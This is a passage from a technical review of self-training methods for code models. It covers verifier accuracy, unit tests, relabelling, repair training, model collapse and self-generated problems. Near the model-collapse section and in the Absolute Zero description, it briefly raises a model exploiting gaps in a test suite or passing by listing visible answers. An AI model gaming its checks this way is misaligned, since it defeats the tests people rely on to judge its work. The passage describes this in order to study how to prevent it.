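*CWM* (2025), the technical report on an open-weights code model from Meta, gives another reason. The team trained the model on repository tasks in three rounds. In each round, they ran online reinforcement learning, sampled from the resulting model, and selected good trajectories, such as long ones that passed all the hidden tests with no tool errors. They then fine-tuned the original checkpoint on these trajectories and used the fine-tuned model to start the next round. Reinforcement learning had introduced some flaws in the model's behavior, such as making editing mistakes. Because the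 team filtered these out of the data and went back to the original checkpoint, the next model had less chance to pick them up.

The fine-tuned CWM models solved 30%, then 37%, then 43% of SWE-bench Verified. Without this data, the fine-tuned model solved almost nothing because it kept making format errors, so the initial 30% probably comes in large part from learning to use the tools properly. The later gains don't come from filtering alone, since every round also included reinforcement learning. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) describes the same pattern in a model built on CWM. That model learned to use Python tools over two rounds of reinforcement learning, and each time the team filtered the correct trajectories and fine-tuned the same starting checkpoint on them.

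Other methods continue from the latest weights. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), a student model learns from a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's, and both carry over to the next round. Because of the averaging, a change in the student that lasts only a few training steps has little effect on the teacher. CodeIt also keeps one model and updates it for a hundred short rounds. Restarting each round would mean relearning everything a hundred times. Butt and colleagues acknowledge that each update isn't guaranteed to improve the model, but they did not find this to be a problem in practice.

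### Keeping or discarding old data

The accepted set can include programs from earlier rounds, a practice called replay, or only the newest ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested replay in the second round of GenX, which trains one model to write programs and another to write tests. Replay improved the program-writing model but made the test-writing model worse.

They explain this by the number of correct examples each writer produces. One sample from the test writer contains up to ten tests, and running a reference solution on the inputs corrects any wrong answers. One sample from the program writer contains a single program, which is unusable if it is wrong. Correct programs are therefore scarcer, so throwing away old ones does more harm than throwing away old tests. The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment was small, with 100 test problems at each level of difficulty.

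The gains from GenX were also modest. Training on the enlarged data instead of one solution per problem raised pass@1 on introductory problems from 20.9% to 23.4%, but pass@10 fell from 40% to 38%, possibly because the added programs lacked variety. Over the three rounds, performance peaked in the second round on introductory problems and in the first on interview-level problems.

Replay should matter more when the problems change between rounds. If every round uses the same problems, the newest model can solve most of them again, and its new programs replace the discarded ones. The CWM team discarded old trajectories, and its model still improved each time. If each round brings new problems, discarding old data removes whole groups of problems from training. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) moved from LeetCode to Codeforces problems between rounds and kept all the earlier data.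 In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), which studies planning tasks rather than code, each generation also trains on solutions from all earlier ones, and the fifth more than doubled the base model's performance.

CodeIt gives the clearest evidence that a model can lose the ability to produce solutions it found in earlier rounds. Its buffer holds every valid program found so far, and each round trains on 90,000 examples from the buffer and 10,000 from the original training data. The buffer draw favours programs that get more of a puzzle's example grids right. When the draw was random instead, the number of puzzles solved at any point in the run barely changed, from 59 to 58 out of 400. But the final model could solve only 38, compared with 49 when the draw favoured better programs.

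For SOAR, Pourcel and colleagues trained on one round's data at a time and afterwards pooled the data from all rounds and all five models. Training on the pool instead of one model's data from a single round raised test scores by 5 to 15 points. The pool also contained other models' programs, so these gains don't show that old rounds are worth keeping. But imitating a bigger model can't fully explain the gains, since the largest model improved by 11.6 points.

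| Work | Starting point for each round | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Original model | Newest round |
| *CWM* | Original checkpoint | Newest round |
| Pourcel and colleagues | Original model | Newest round, then a pool from all rounds and models |
| Wang, Yuan and colleagues | Original model | All rounds |
| *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* | Original model | All rounds |
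| Butt and colleagues | Latest model | All rounds, favouring programs that fit real puzzles |
| *On-Policy Self-Training* | Latest model | New problems each round |

### Relabelling failures

Discarding failed programs is simplest, but on hard problems it can mean discarding every program. CodeIt instead changes the puzzle's expected output to match what the program produced, which is called hindsight relabelling. If the odd-numbers task consisted only of example inputs and outputs, changing the expected answer from 12 to 13 would turn the program that ignored positions into a valid training example.

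ARC puzzles are tasks of this kind, so relabelling one takes a single run of the program. Most coding problems come with a written description, and a relabelled program would need a new description. A person or model would have to write "add up the odd numbers" in place of "add up the odd numbers at even positions", and could get it wrong.

Butt and colleagues used a small model with 220 million parameters to write programs in a special-purpose language for manipulating grids. They first trained it on 400 hand-written solutions and thousands of random mutations of them. In each round, the model wrote up to 24 programs for each of the 400 evaluation puzzles. When they kept only programs that got all of a puzzle's examples right, progress stopped after about 30 rounds, with 42 puzzles solved in total. A baseline that just kept mutating the hand-written programs also solved 42.

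The version without relabelling also drew from its buffer at random, so it should be compared with the random-draw version described above. In that comparison, relabelling raised the number of puzzles solved over the whole run from 42 to 58, and the number solved by the final model from 24 to 38.

Relabelling made much less difference in SOAR. Pourcel and colleagues tried different ways of choosing up to 50 programs per puzzle, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the chosen programs, and then gave it 3,000 new attempts at each puzzle.

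| Programs used for training | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 29.3 |
| Correct programs only | 34.7 |
| Random programs, relabelled | 32.4 |
| Most accurate programs, relabelled | 34.3 |
| Half most accurate, half least accurate, relabelled | 36.5 |

Relabelling random failures did worse than discarding them. Training on the best mixture beat training on correct programs alone by 1.8 points, or about seven puzzles out of 400. The training programs came from the same 400 puzzles, so part of each gain may be recall.

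The two results are compatible if relabelling mainly helps when successes are scarce. CodeIt's small model rarely solved anything, so filtering left it with little to train on. SOAR's larger model already solved nearly 30% of the puzzles, with thousands of attempts at each, and its correct programs made a usable training set.

### Training on repairs

A model can also try to fix its failed program instead of changing the problem to fit it. Given the program and the resulting error, the model writes a new version. If that version passes, it can be added to the accepted set as the target of either an ordinary example, with only the problem as input, or a repair example, whose input also includes the failed program and the error.

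For the odd-numbers problem, a repair example would contain the program that ignores positions, a message that the result was 13 and should have been 12, and the corrected program. Training on successful first attempts makes good programs more likely, but it gives the model no practice at working out from a wrong result which condition is missing. Repairs also cover problems that the model can't solve at the first attempt, which are the ones the accepted set most lacks.

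SOAR spends half of its 6,000 attempts on repairs. It chooses programs to repair by balancing those that already get many examples right against those it has explored less. When a 14-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned did both the sampling and the repairs, the repairs added 5.2 points to the 29.7% of puzzles solved by sampling. After the repair model was fine-tuned on successful repairs, its repairs of the same starting programs added 13.2 points. Selecting repairs to cover both nearly right and badly wrong programs, instead of at random, changed the result by only 0.2 points.

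Practice at repairing also seems to improve first attempts. When Pourcel and colleagues trained one model to both sample and repair, it solved 39.8% of the puzzles by sampling alone, compared with 36.5% for a model trained only to sample. The joint model may simply have benefited from more training examples, but van der Vleuten (2023) found the same effect in *Dr. Boot*, using CodeT5 on ordinary Python problems. Adding repairs to the loop improved CodeT5 even when it made no repairs at test time.

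AuXSpec shows how much of the accepted set can come from repairs. Wang, Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B to write programs in Lean and to write specifications, which state what a correct output is without saying how to compute it. An output was accepted if it compiled, passed its tests and satisfied language-model judges. In each round, the model made one attempt at each problem and task, then up to eight repairs, or up to sixteen in the last round. The paper calls this sequence a chain.

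Over three rounds, the model produced 12,225 chains, of which 4,960 were accepted. In the first round, only 685 of the 2,268 accepted chains passed on the first attempt, so a loop without repairs would have discarded the other 70%. In the last round, which used a harder set of specification tasks, 290 of the 298 accepted chains needed at least one repair.

These chains contributed 6,652 training examples, some of which were repair examples. For 2,800 others, Wang, Yuan and colleagues rewrote the whole chain as a single answer, with reasoning that goes through the first attempt, the feedback and the fix before giving the final version. These rewritten examples can teach the model to look for mistakes before giving its final answer.

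The first round added about 3,800 examples, nearly all on problems that were already in the training data. It raised pass@4 from 30.7% to 39.3% on specifications and from 38.0% to 52.0% on programs. Two more rounds, together with the new Codeforces problems, raised the specification score to 47.3%, but the program score fell to 48.7%. The test set has 300 problems, so this drop is about ten problems and could be chance.

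AuXSpec is only partly self-training, because almost two-thirds of its 19,492 fine-tuning examples came from a pipeline built on other models, in which Kimi-K3 did the writing and repairing. Fine-tuning on all of this data raised pass@1 on specifications from 4.5% to 18.7%, and the online reinforcement learning that followed produced a larger gain, to 65.7%.

Training on repairs can be worthwhile even when repair is a poor strategy at test time. Van der Vleuten found that drawing new samples at test time was probably better than making the same number of repairs. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports a similar result for code models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Starting over gave the best pass rate for the two smaller models, and no method was clearly better for the largest. Showing the smaller models their own failed program lowered their pass rates by 6 to 7 points, and real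 error messages helped no more than a placebo.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) is more favourable to repair. All seven models it covers improved, with most of the gain in the first two repair rounds. But this is a weak comparison, because the baseline is a single attempt and a second independent attempt would also raise the score. The models fixed undefined names, which the error message identifies, at a high rate. They had the most trouble with assertion errors, where the program runs but gives the wrong answer and the model has to find the cause.

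The larger AuXSpec model benefited much more from repair after it was trained on repairs. On specifications for 75 contest problems, it solved 82.7% within 16 calls when it repaired its work using feedback from the compiler and the judges, compared with 61.3% for 16 independent attempts. With compiler messages alone, it solved only 44.0%, because each repair chain stopped as soon as its output compiled, so the model never saw the judges' objections.

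## How accurate does the verifier have to be?

The accuracy a verifier needs depends on how often the model is right, because even a small error rate adds up when nearly every program is wrong. Two rates describe the verifier. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the chance that it accepts a correct program, which is the same as its recall. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the model writes a correct program with chance p, then

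precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

The numerator is the share of samples that are correct and pass, and the denominator adds the share that are wrong and pass. A verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 gives these results:

| Chance that the model is right (p) | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% |

The same verifier is therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, which the model could learn most from. In a thousand samples on a problem with p = 0.01, ten are correct. The verifier accepts nine of those and 99 of the 990 wrong ones, so only 9 of the 108 accepted samples are correct.

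Lowering the FPR helps far more here than raising the TPR. At p = 0.01 and an FPR of 0.1, accepting every correct program would raise precision only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the FPR to 0.01 instead would raise it to 48%, and reaching 90% would require an FPR of about 0.001. Precision also rises as the model improves. If training on other problems lifts p from 1% to 5%, the same verifier's precision goes from 8% to 32%. This assumes the FPR stays constant, which is doubtful because a better model's mistakes may be harder to catch.

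### Swapping the filter

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues directly tested how much the verifier's precision matters. In their first task, a model receives a one-paragraph brief and writes a complete game project for the Godot engine, including configuration, scenes and scripts. One broken script can stop the whole project from running.

One study compared two automatic checks. The strict one launches the project without a display and accepts it only if the engine exits normally and prints no parse, load or resource errors. The lenient one opens the project and quits, and the engine can exit normally even if the scripts contain parse errors. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fine-tuned on 111 finished projects, wrote eight candidates for each of the 111 training briefs. The lenient check accepted 887 of the 888 candidates, but only 73 of those passed the strict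 check. If we treat the strict check as correct, the lenient check has a false positive rate of 99.9% and provides almost no information.

After removing duplicates and keeping at most two projects per brief, Zhou and colleagues had 67 projects that passed the strict check. They added these to the original 111 and retrained from the base model. On 25 briefs from four kinds of game absent from training, the share of candidates that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, and it kept rising in later rounds. They then repeated the first round with the lenient check, again using 67 projects, of which 54 would have failed the strict check. This time the clean-launch rate was 8.6%, no improvement on the original 8.8%.

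The number of projects mattered much less. Eight projects that passed the strict check raised the rate to 11.3%, while 67 exact copies of the original training projects lowered it to 5.6%.

The strict check selects for clean launches, which are also the main measure, so some improvement is unsurprising. Zhou and colleagues built a dummy project with a few moving objects. It launched cleanly, but a separate judge found that it followed none of the 25 briefs. By that judge's count, the share of candidates that both launched and followed their brief rose from 5.0% to 7.4% in the first round. The strict check therefore helped with more than launching, even though it didn't take the brief into account.

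### What wrong programs cost

To test the effect of correctness itself, Zhou and colleagues used introductory APPS problems and their unit tests. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 300 solutions, after which its pass@1 on 470 test problems was 20.4%. The model then wrote eight programs for each of 1,500 training problems, and from these they built three alternative training sets of 1,300 programs each. Training on programs that passed every test raised pass@1 to 25.5%. Training on programs that passed at least half the tests, but not all, raised it to 22.5%. Training on programs that had valid syntax but failed at least one test left pass@1 almost unchanged at 20.3% and lowered pass@8 from 41.5% to 38.3%.

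Next, they varied precision by starting with 1,300 passing programs and replacing some with an equal number of wrong programs for the same problems. The table shows the average gain in pass@1 over 23 training runs, and what the gain would be if it were exactly proportional to precision.

| Precision of the training set | Gain (points) | Proportional gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
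| 87.5% | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 75% | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The fit is very close. If the rule held everywhere, the verifier in the opening example would deliver 90% of the possible gain on problems the model solves half the time, but only 8% on those it solves once in a hundred attempts. But the experiment didn't test precision below 25%, so the 8% figure is an extrapolation.

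The rule also can't hold for every kind of wrong program. It predicts no gain from a set with no correct programs. The set of programs with valid syntax fits that prediction, but the set of half-passing programs, which also contained no correct ones, produced a gain of 2.1 points. A program that passes most of its tests probably contains much of the right algorithm, so training on it can still help.

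Rejecting correct programs had almost no effect on pass@1. Zhou and colleagues drew 48 samples per problem and built training sets of 944 programs, always with the same number for each problem. When they hid three quarters of the correct programs for every problem and built the set from the rest, pass@1 fell by 0.03 points. When they replaced a quarter of the set with wrong programs, it fell by 1.58 points.

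A rerun suggests that wrong programs do more harm than just displacing correct ones. Replacing a quarter of the training set with wrong programs lowered the score by 2.17 points in the rerun. Removing that quarter lowered it by 0.91 points, and replacing it with copies of the remaining correct programs caused no measurable drop.

Low recall was harmless partly because the experiment kept every problem in the set. In an ordinary round, a problem with only one correct sample drops out if the verifier rejects that sample. On average, N samples yield N·p·TPR correct programs in the accepted set, so halving the TPR reduces that number as much as halving the number of samples. More sampling can make up for this, unless the verifier rejects every correct program for a problem. More sampling can't improve precision, because it increases the number of correct and wrong programs accepted by the same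 factor.

Zhou and colleagues tested this trade-off by combining two filters with two sampling budgets. Going from 8 to 32 samples per problem added 1.62 points when programs had to pass every test, but 0.31 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, when the filter accepted half-passing programs. The strict filter with 8 samples still beat the weaker one with 32 by 1.78 points. Under the strict filter, the extra samples added correct programs for more problems, while under the weaker one they mostly added half-passing programs.

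### Why the costs reverse in online training

When the verifier rejects a correct program, the self-training loop leaves it out of the training data, but online reinforcement learning counts it as a failure and makes the model less likely to produce it. Zhou and colleagues repeated their comparison using GRPO, an online method that compares each program's score with the average for its group. They used 50 problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and sampled programs in groups of eight. One faulty verifier accepted 25% of wrong programs, and the other rejected 25% of correct ones.

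| | No errors | Accepts 25% of wrong programs | Rejects 25% of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that provide no training signal | 48.8% | 36.7% | 14.1% |
| Average gradient size | 0.293 | 0.318 | 0.405 |
| True pass rate of the model's samples | 69.6% | 62.9% | 60.8% |

A group provides no signal if all eight programs get the same verdict, as happens when all eight are correct and the verifier is perfect. If the verifier wrongly rejects two of the eight correct programs, the average reward drops to 0.75, those two programs get a weight of −0.75 each, and training pushes the model away from correct work. If the verifier wrongly rejects 25% of correct programs, about 90% of all-correct groups contain at least one such error. False positives can't affect these groups, because they contain no wrong programs to accept.

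By the same reasoning, false positives should do more damage on problems that the model almost never solves. Most groups of samples for these problems contain only wrong programs, so if the verifier mistakenly accepts one, that program gets a large positive weight. The GRPO experiment excluded such problems. Its evidence on test scores is also weaker than its evidence on training. The model whose verifier rejected correct programs scored 1.9 points lower on 150 test problems than the one whose verifier accepted wrong programs, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 5.1 points lower to 1.0 point higher.

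The two faulty verifiers had the same Youden index, which is TPR minus FPR, or the average difference in score between a correct program and a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis of GRPO by Rad and colleagues in which this index alone determines whether wrong reasoning spreads or dies out. But Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers with the same index can still train a model differently.

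In work by Plesner and colleagues, online training stayed within 2 points of an error-free run with up to 15% of verdicts wrong. Those errors were random and changed on each pass through the data, so they could partly cancel out, whereas the errors from a faulty unit test are the same every time.

### Unit tests

Measured error rates for test suites can be close to those in the opening example. *UniCode* (2025) evaluates model-written suites of 50 tests on 80 problems, using an average of about 200 programs of known correctness per problem. The suites accept 94.5% of the correct programs and 14% of the wrong ones. By the formula, their precision would be 87% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.1 and 6% at p = 0.01.

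Published false-positive rates need careful reading, because some papers use the term for the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is one minus precision. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a rate of 1.85% in this sense: of 216 repairs that passed the tests but differed from the reference solution, four were wrong. It also quotes a false-positive rate of 6.5% for LiveCodeBench, from a sample of 101. The 1.85% depends on the models that wrote the repairs as well as on the tests. Weaker models would write more wrong programs, so a larger share of the accepted ones would be wrong.

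Small test sets let many wrong programs through. In *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems, every model's score falls as the number of tests grows, including those of strong reasoning models. If a program has to pass every test, adding tests can't raise the FPR, but it can lower the TPR when some of the new tests are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that generated tests cut the average FPR from 8.27% to 2.11% but also rejected some correct solutions on 134 of 257 problems.

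Even rare mistakes in tests matter when suites are large. If one test in a hundred has a wrong expected answer, about 40% of 50-test suites contain at least one such test, and those suites reject every correct program. One way around this is to choose the program that passes the most tests instead of requiring it to pass all of them. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model wrote worse individual tests than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but a hundred of its tests used this way worked better than a hundred of Llama's, possibly because they were more varied.

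The FPR also depends on which wrong programs the tests must catch. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) describes a test-generation method that scored nearly 100% on the full pool of wrong programs but only just over 50% on a set chosen for distinct kinds of error. This suggests many wrong programs contain the same easily caught mistakes. If self-training removes those mistakes first, the remaining wrong programs will be the kind that tests miss, and the FPR will rise over the rounds.

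*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025) found much worse problems with model-written tests. Human experts reviewed the tests for 300 Python samples. Only 21% of the tests were correct and complete, while another 54% were correct but incomplete. Of the programs that the model-written tests had rejected, 49% passed tests written by junior experts.

They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 140,000 programs. Half were a fixed set from public collections of competitive-programming code. In most experiments the stronger DeepSeek-V3 wrote the other half, so the model was imitating a teacher rather than self-training. Requiring the generated programs to pass two tests instead of one improved pass@1 by 3 points. Requiring three or four made it worse and shifted the training set towards easier problems. Accepting programs that passed 60% to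 80% of their tests generally worked better than requiring them to pass every test, but on a difficult benchmark this helped only with the more thorough test suites. With the weakest suites, the lower threshold let in too many bad programs.

These results seem to contradict the APPS experiments, where the strictest filter was best. The results probably differ because the APPS experiments used established tests and the same problems at every level of precision, so a strict filter mainly removed wrong programs. With faulty tests, a strict filter also removed correct programs, and with them many hard problems. When Gureja and colleagues kept the problems fixed, training on programs that passed the tests produced a model 3 points better than training on programs that failed. The strict filter's lead on APPS also shrank to about 1 point when Zhou and colleagues compared it with a realistic relaxed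 filter, which accepted every program that passed at least half of the tests, including fully correct ones.

### Learned verifiers

A verifier can be a model that learns to predict test results and then scores programs without running them. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, 2025) uses such a verifier in a method called µCODE. In each round, a Llama model makes up to three attempts at each of 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection, and receives the results of the public tests after each attempt. The verifier trains on the full test results. The Llama model then trains to produce the verifier's highest-scoring program for each problem, regardless of its earlier attempts.

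With a 1-billion-parameter model, training on the program the verifier ranked highest worked better than training on a program known to pass all the tests. This is surprising because the verifier learned about correctness only from those tests. One possible reason is that the ranking supplies a program to train on even when none passes. The verifier may also favour clear, typical programs that are easier to imitate. The advantage was less consistent with an 8-billion-parameter model. Compared with training on successful attempts, µCODE raised the MBPP score from 57.7% to 62.3% but lowered the HumanEval score from 59.8% to 57.9%.

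Using the verifier to choose among five programs at each attempt gives a more direct measure of its accuracy. On MBPP, the smaller µCODE model solved 37.9% of problems when programs were chosen at random and 45.1% when they were chosen with the verifier. Choosing by public tests raised this to 49.8%, and using the verifier only to break ties raised it to 50.7%.

A learned verifier also goes out of date as the model changes. Jain and colleagues found that a verifier trained on the current model's programs did up to 4.3 points better at this kind of selection than one trained on the original model's programs. So in a loop with many rounds, the verifier needs retraining too.

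Researchers can retrain a verifier on its false positives. In *Iterative Self-Training for Code Generation via Reinforced Re-Ranking*, Sorokin, Sedykh and Malykh (2025) trained a model to rank correct programs above wrong ones, then used its scores as the reward for training a code model. They ran the code model's programs on tests and trained the ranker further on wrong programs that it had ranked highly. The average score across eight programming languages went from 69.9% to 69.7%, and a version refined with self-training examples reached 70.9%, but changes this small could easily be chance.

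### Agreement among samples

Another approach relies on agreement between independent attempts. *UCoder* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had Qwen2.5-Coder models write their own problems, with about 100 tests and 128 programs for each problem. It then grouped programs that passed exactly the same tests and trained on a program from the largest group. This assumes that correct programs all behave alike, while wrong ones fail in different ways.

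They support this with a theorem. Let n be the number of programs, T the number of tests, and c the highest chance that two wrong programs give the same output on a test. Let δ be the chance that the sample contains too few correct programs. If there are enough tests, the largest group is correct with probability at least

1 − δ − n²·c^T

For 128 programs and 100 tests, the last term is negligible at c = 0.8 and about 0.44 at c = 0.9. At c = 0.95 it is far above 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

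The bigger weakness is the exponent, which is valid only if agreement on one test is independent of agreement on the next. Wrong programs often share a mistake. In the odd-numbers problem, all programs that ignore positions return the same wrong answer for any given list. With a 17% success rate, 128 samples contain about 22 correct programs, and 30 programs that ignore positions would outvote them. Agreement is therefore unreliable whenever one wrong answer is more common than the right one, which is more likely on hard problems.

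With the 7-billion-parameter model, Wu and colleagues' selection method scored 72.0% on MBPP, compared with 65.6% for choosing at random among successful programs, but random choice was slightly better on one set of code-completion tasks. Six more rounds raised the MBPP score to 85.2% and the LiveCodeBench score from 13.0% to 22.9%. The 32-billion-parameter model gained less. In its best round, its MBPP score rose from 86.2% to 89.7%, while its LiveCodeBench score fell from 22.1% to 21.4%. The smaller model's published scores for rounds two and four are identical on all ten benchmarks, which suggests a copying error, so some of the round-by-round figures may be wrong.

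### The model's own judgement

Lee and Liang's Self-Verified Distillation relies only on the model's judgement of its own solutions. The model first guesses the question from the solution and compares its guess with the real question. It then checks the solution's facts and logic, and finally its correctness. In the strictest version, each check runs five times, and the solution must pass all fifteen.

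Repeating a weak check can make verification much stricter if a solution has to pass every time. Suppose a correct solution passes each check 95% of the time and a wrong one 70% of the time. If the checks were independent, 46% of correct solutions would pass all fifteen, but only 0.5% of wrong ones would. Repetition helps less than this because a model that misreads a problem once will often misread it again. More varied checks may help more. On mathematics, the three-part check produced an average gain of 8.4 points, compared with 4.9 for repeatedly asking whether the solution was correct.

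Strict checking also requires generating enough samples, because otherwise too few pass to train on. With eight samples per question and all fifteen checks, the average gain on coding was 2.1 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, 4.2 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 5.0 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Lee and Liang warn that the method can reinforce systematic mistakes, because the model judges its own answers.

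A separate model can judge programs instead of tests. Gureja and colleagues let GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet choose which programs to train on. The results were about as good as with the thorough test suites, even though only about a third of the selections overlapped. The judges and the tests probably made different mistakes, which is a reason to combine them.

### How good a filter must be to prevent collapse

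Model collapse is the decline in quality that can occur when models train on generated data. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, work out how good a filter must be to prevent it in a simple case. A generator assigns one of two labels to each data point and gets a fraction e of them wrong. A filter removes some of the labels, and a new classifier trains on an unlimited supply of the rest. The new classifier becomes perfect if

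e < 1 / (1 + FPR/TPR)

and gets everything wrong if e is above this limit. Rearranging gives e·FPR < (1 − e)·TPR, which means that the accepted set must contain more correct labels than wrong ones. The required precision is just over 50%.

The 50% threshold comes from having only two labels. All the wrong labels for an example are the same, so the model learns whichever label is more common. Wrong programs can differ from each other in many ways, so the threshold needn't apply to code, and the APPS experiments still showed gains at 25% precision.

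The threshold was also lower in an experiment where Feng and colleagues trained transformers to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices. The generator's answers were within 1% of the truth for about 20% of matrices. A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the generator, while one trained on perfectly filtered answers was nearly twice as accurate as the generator. The new model matched the generator when the filter kept all the correct answers and roughly 54% of the wrong ones, a precision of about 32%.

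They also found that a model that writes better summaries isn't necessarily better at selecting them. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model wrote better news summaries than the Llama 2 generator, but using it to select the generator's summaries worked about as well as choosing at random. Letting the generator select its own summaries worked better.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu et al., 2025) extends the theory to many rounds, using linear regression. The verifier has its own estimate of the true answer and accepts any data point close enough to that estimate. If the number of accepted samples keeps growing, the model's expected squared distance from the verifier's estimate shrinks towards zero, so the model converges to that estimate even if it is wrong. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same estimate.

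A made-up example shows how early gains can reverse. Suppose the true value is 0, the verifier's estimate is 1, and the model starts at −3. If each round halves the model's distance to the verifier's estimate, the model moves to −1, 0, 0.5 and 0.75. Its error falls from 3 to 0 in two rounds, then rises towards 1. With a perfect verifier, whose estimate is 0, the error would shrink every round.

Yi and colleagues tested the theory on a small image generator initially trained on only 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, they kept the 10% of its images that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, quality improved quickly, then levelled off a little below that of a generator trained on all 60,000. Weaker verifiers led to an earlier plateau or a decline.

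A test suite that always misses the same case is the code equivalent of a biased estimate. If no test uses an empty list, programs that crash on empty lists pass in every round, even before the model learns to exploit the gap. A proof checker would catch the crash only if the specification covers empty lists.

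## Where do new problems come from once the old ones are solved?

New problems can come from people or from a model, and they are needed because the model being trained learns less from a fixed set after every round. Easy problems supply most of the accepted programs, but once the model solves them 95% of the time, more training can raise their pass rate by five points at most. The hardest problems still supply almost no programs. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), on mathematical optimisation problems, describes a pool that excludes problems the current model always solves and those it never solves.

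Writing more problems by hand brings back the human work that self-training reduces. A model can write any number of problems, but each one needs a check that is correct even though no person has reviewed it.

### Puzzles that contain their own check

*Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai, 2022) gets new problems by having a language model write programming puzzles. A puzzle is a short Python function that takes a candidate answer and returns True if the answer is right. The solver writes a second function that produces such an answer. In one puzzle written by Codex, the solver must find the number that, added to 50,000, makes 174,653. Nobody needs to know the answer in advance, because running the puzzle checks any candidate, and there is no English description to misread.

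They started with 155 training puzzles, without solutions, and three sizes of the open model GPT-Neo. Each round had four steps.

1. The model reads a random selection of training puzzles and writes new ones. A filter removes duplicates, invalid code and trivial puzzles, such as those that some whole number from −10 to 100 solves. About half of the puzzles fail this filter.
2. The model makes 128 attempts at each remaining puzzle.
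3. The Python interpreter runs every attempt, with a one-second limit. Up to eight correct solutions per puzzle go into the accepted set, with preference for the shortest.
4. The model trains on the accepted pairs of puzzles and solutions.

They ran two rounds. The first produced 25,000 pairs per model and went slowly because the untrained models wrote so much invalid output. The second produced a million pairs, but most of the improvement came from the first. They stopped after the second round because it had added little for the resources it used.

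The table shows how the largest GPT-Neo model, with 2.7 billion parameters, did on 228 test puzzles after training on different data.

| Training data | pass@100 |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| 635 verified solutions to the original training puzzles | 10.5% |
| 1 million verified pairs from the 125-million-parameter model | 15.4% |
| 1 million verified pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter model | 18.9% |
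| 1 million verified pairs from the model itself | 20.6% |
| 1 million unverified pairs from Codex | 21.5% |
| 1 million verified pairs from Codex | 38.2% |

Only the fifth row is self-training. The same teacher wrote both sets in the last two rows, so the difference between them isolates the interpreter's contribution, which is large. The model even learned from puzzles written by a model from the same family less than a twentieth of its size, so the data didn't have to come from a model that was better at programming.

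Haluptzok and colleagues did not ask for hard puzzles because they thought that hard puzzles very different from the test puzzles might not help. This may be one reason that forty times as much data added so little in the second round, since nothing in the prompt reflected what the model could already solve.

### Absolute Zero: a reward for proposing

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to write problems and to solve them, with a different prompt for each role. The only example the model received at the start was a program that returns its input unchanged. They used online reinforcement learning, so their results are only indirect evidence about the self-training loop.

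Every task comes from a triple of program, input and output, with one part hidden. One such triple is the correct odd-numbers program from earlier, the input [5, 8, 7, 1] and the output 12.

- Deduction: the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output, 12.
- Abduction: the solver sees the program and the output, and finds an input that produces it. The list [5, 0, 7] is as good an answer as the original.
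- Induction: the solver sees some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes the program. Other pairs stay hidden and serve as tests, which makes it harder to pass by listing the visible answers.

Training repeats the following steps.

1. For deduction and abduction, the proposer reads a few past tasks, with an instruction to write something different, and produces a program and an input. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
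2. A Python executor runs the program to get the output. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden modules or give different outputs on two runs.
3. The solver attempts the valid tasks, and the executor checks its answers.
4. The solver earns a reward for each correct answer, and the proposer earns one that depends on how often the solver succeeded.
5. One update trains the model in both roles.

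The proposer gets nothing for a task that the solver always or never solves. Otherwise it gets 1 minus the observed solve rate. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, although the formula pays more for a task solved once in eight attempts (0.875) than for one solved four times (0.5). Their description is still fair once chance comes in, because a very hard task usually earns zero. If the true solve rate is p and the solver makes n attempts, the expected reward is

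1 − (1 − p)^n − p

which is the chance of at least one success minus the average solve rate. With eight attempts, this comes to 0.07 at p = 1%, 0.65 at p = 26%, 0.50 at p = 50% and 0.10 at p = 90%. The peak is at about 26%, and it moves towards harder tasks as the number of attempts grows.

Training raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average score from 56.6% to 61.6% on three coding benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics benchmarks. The trained model's combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems. Although its training used no curated problems, it still relied on human data, because the starting model had already learned from a great deal of human code.

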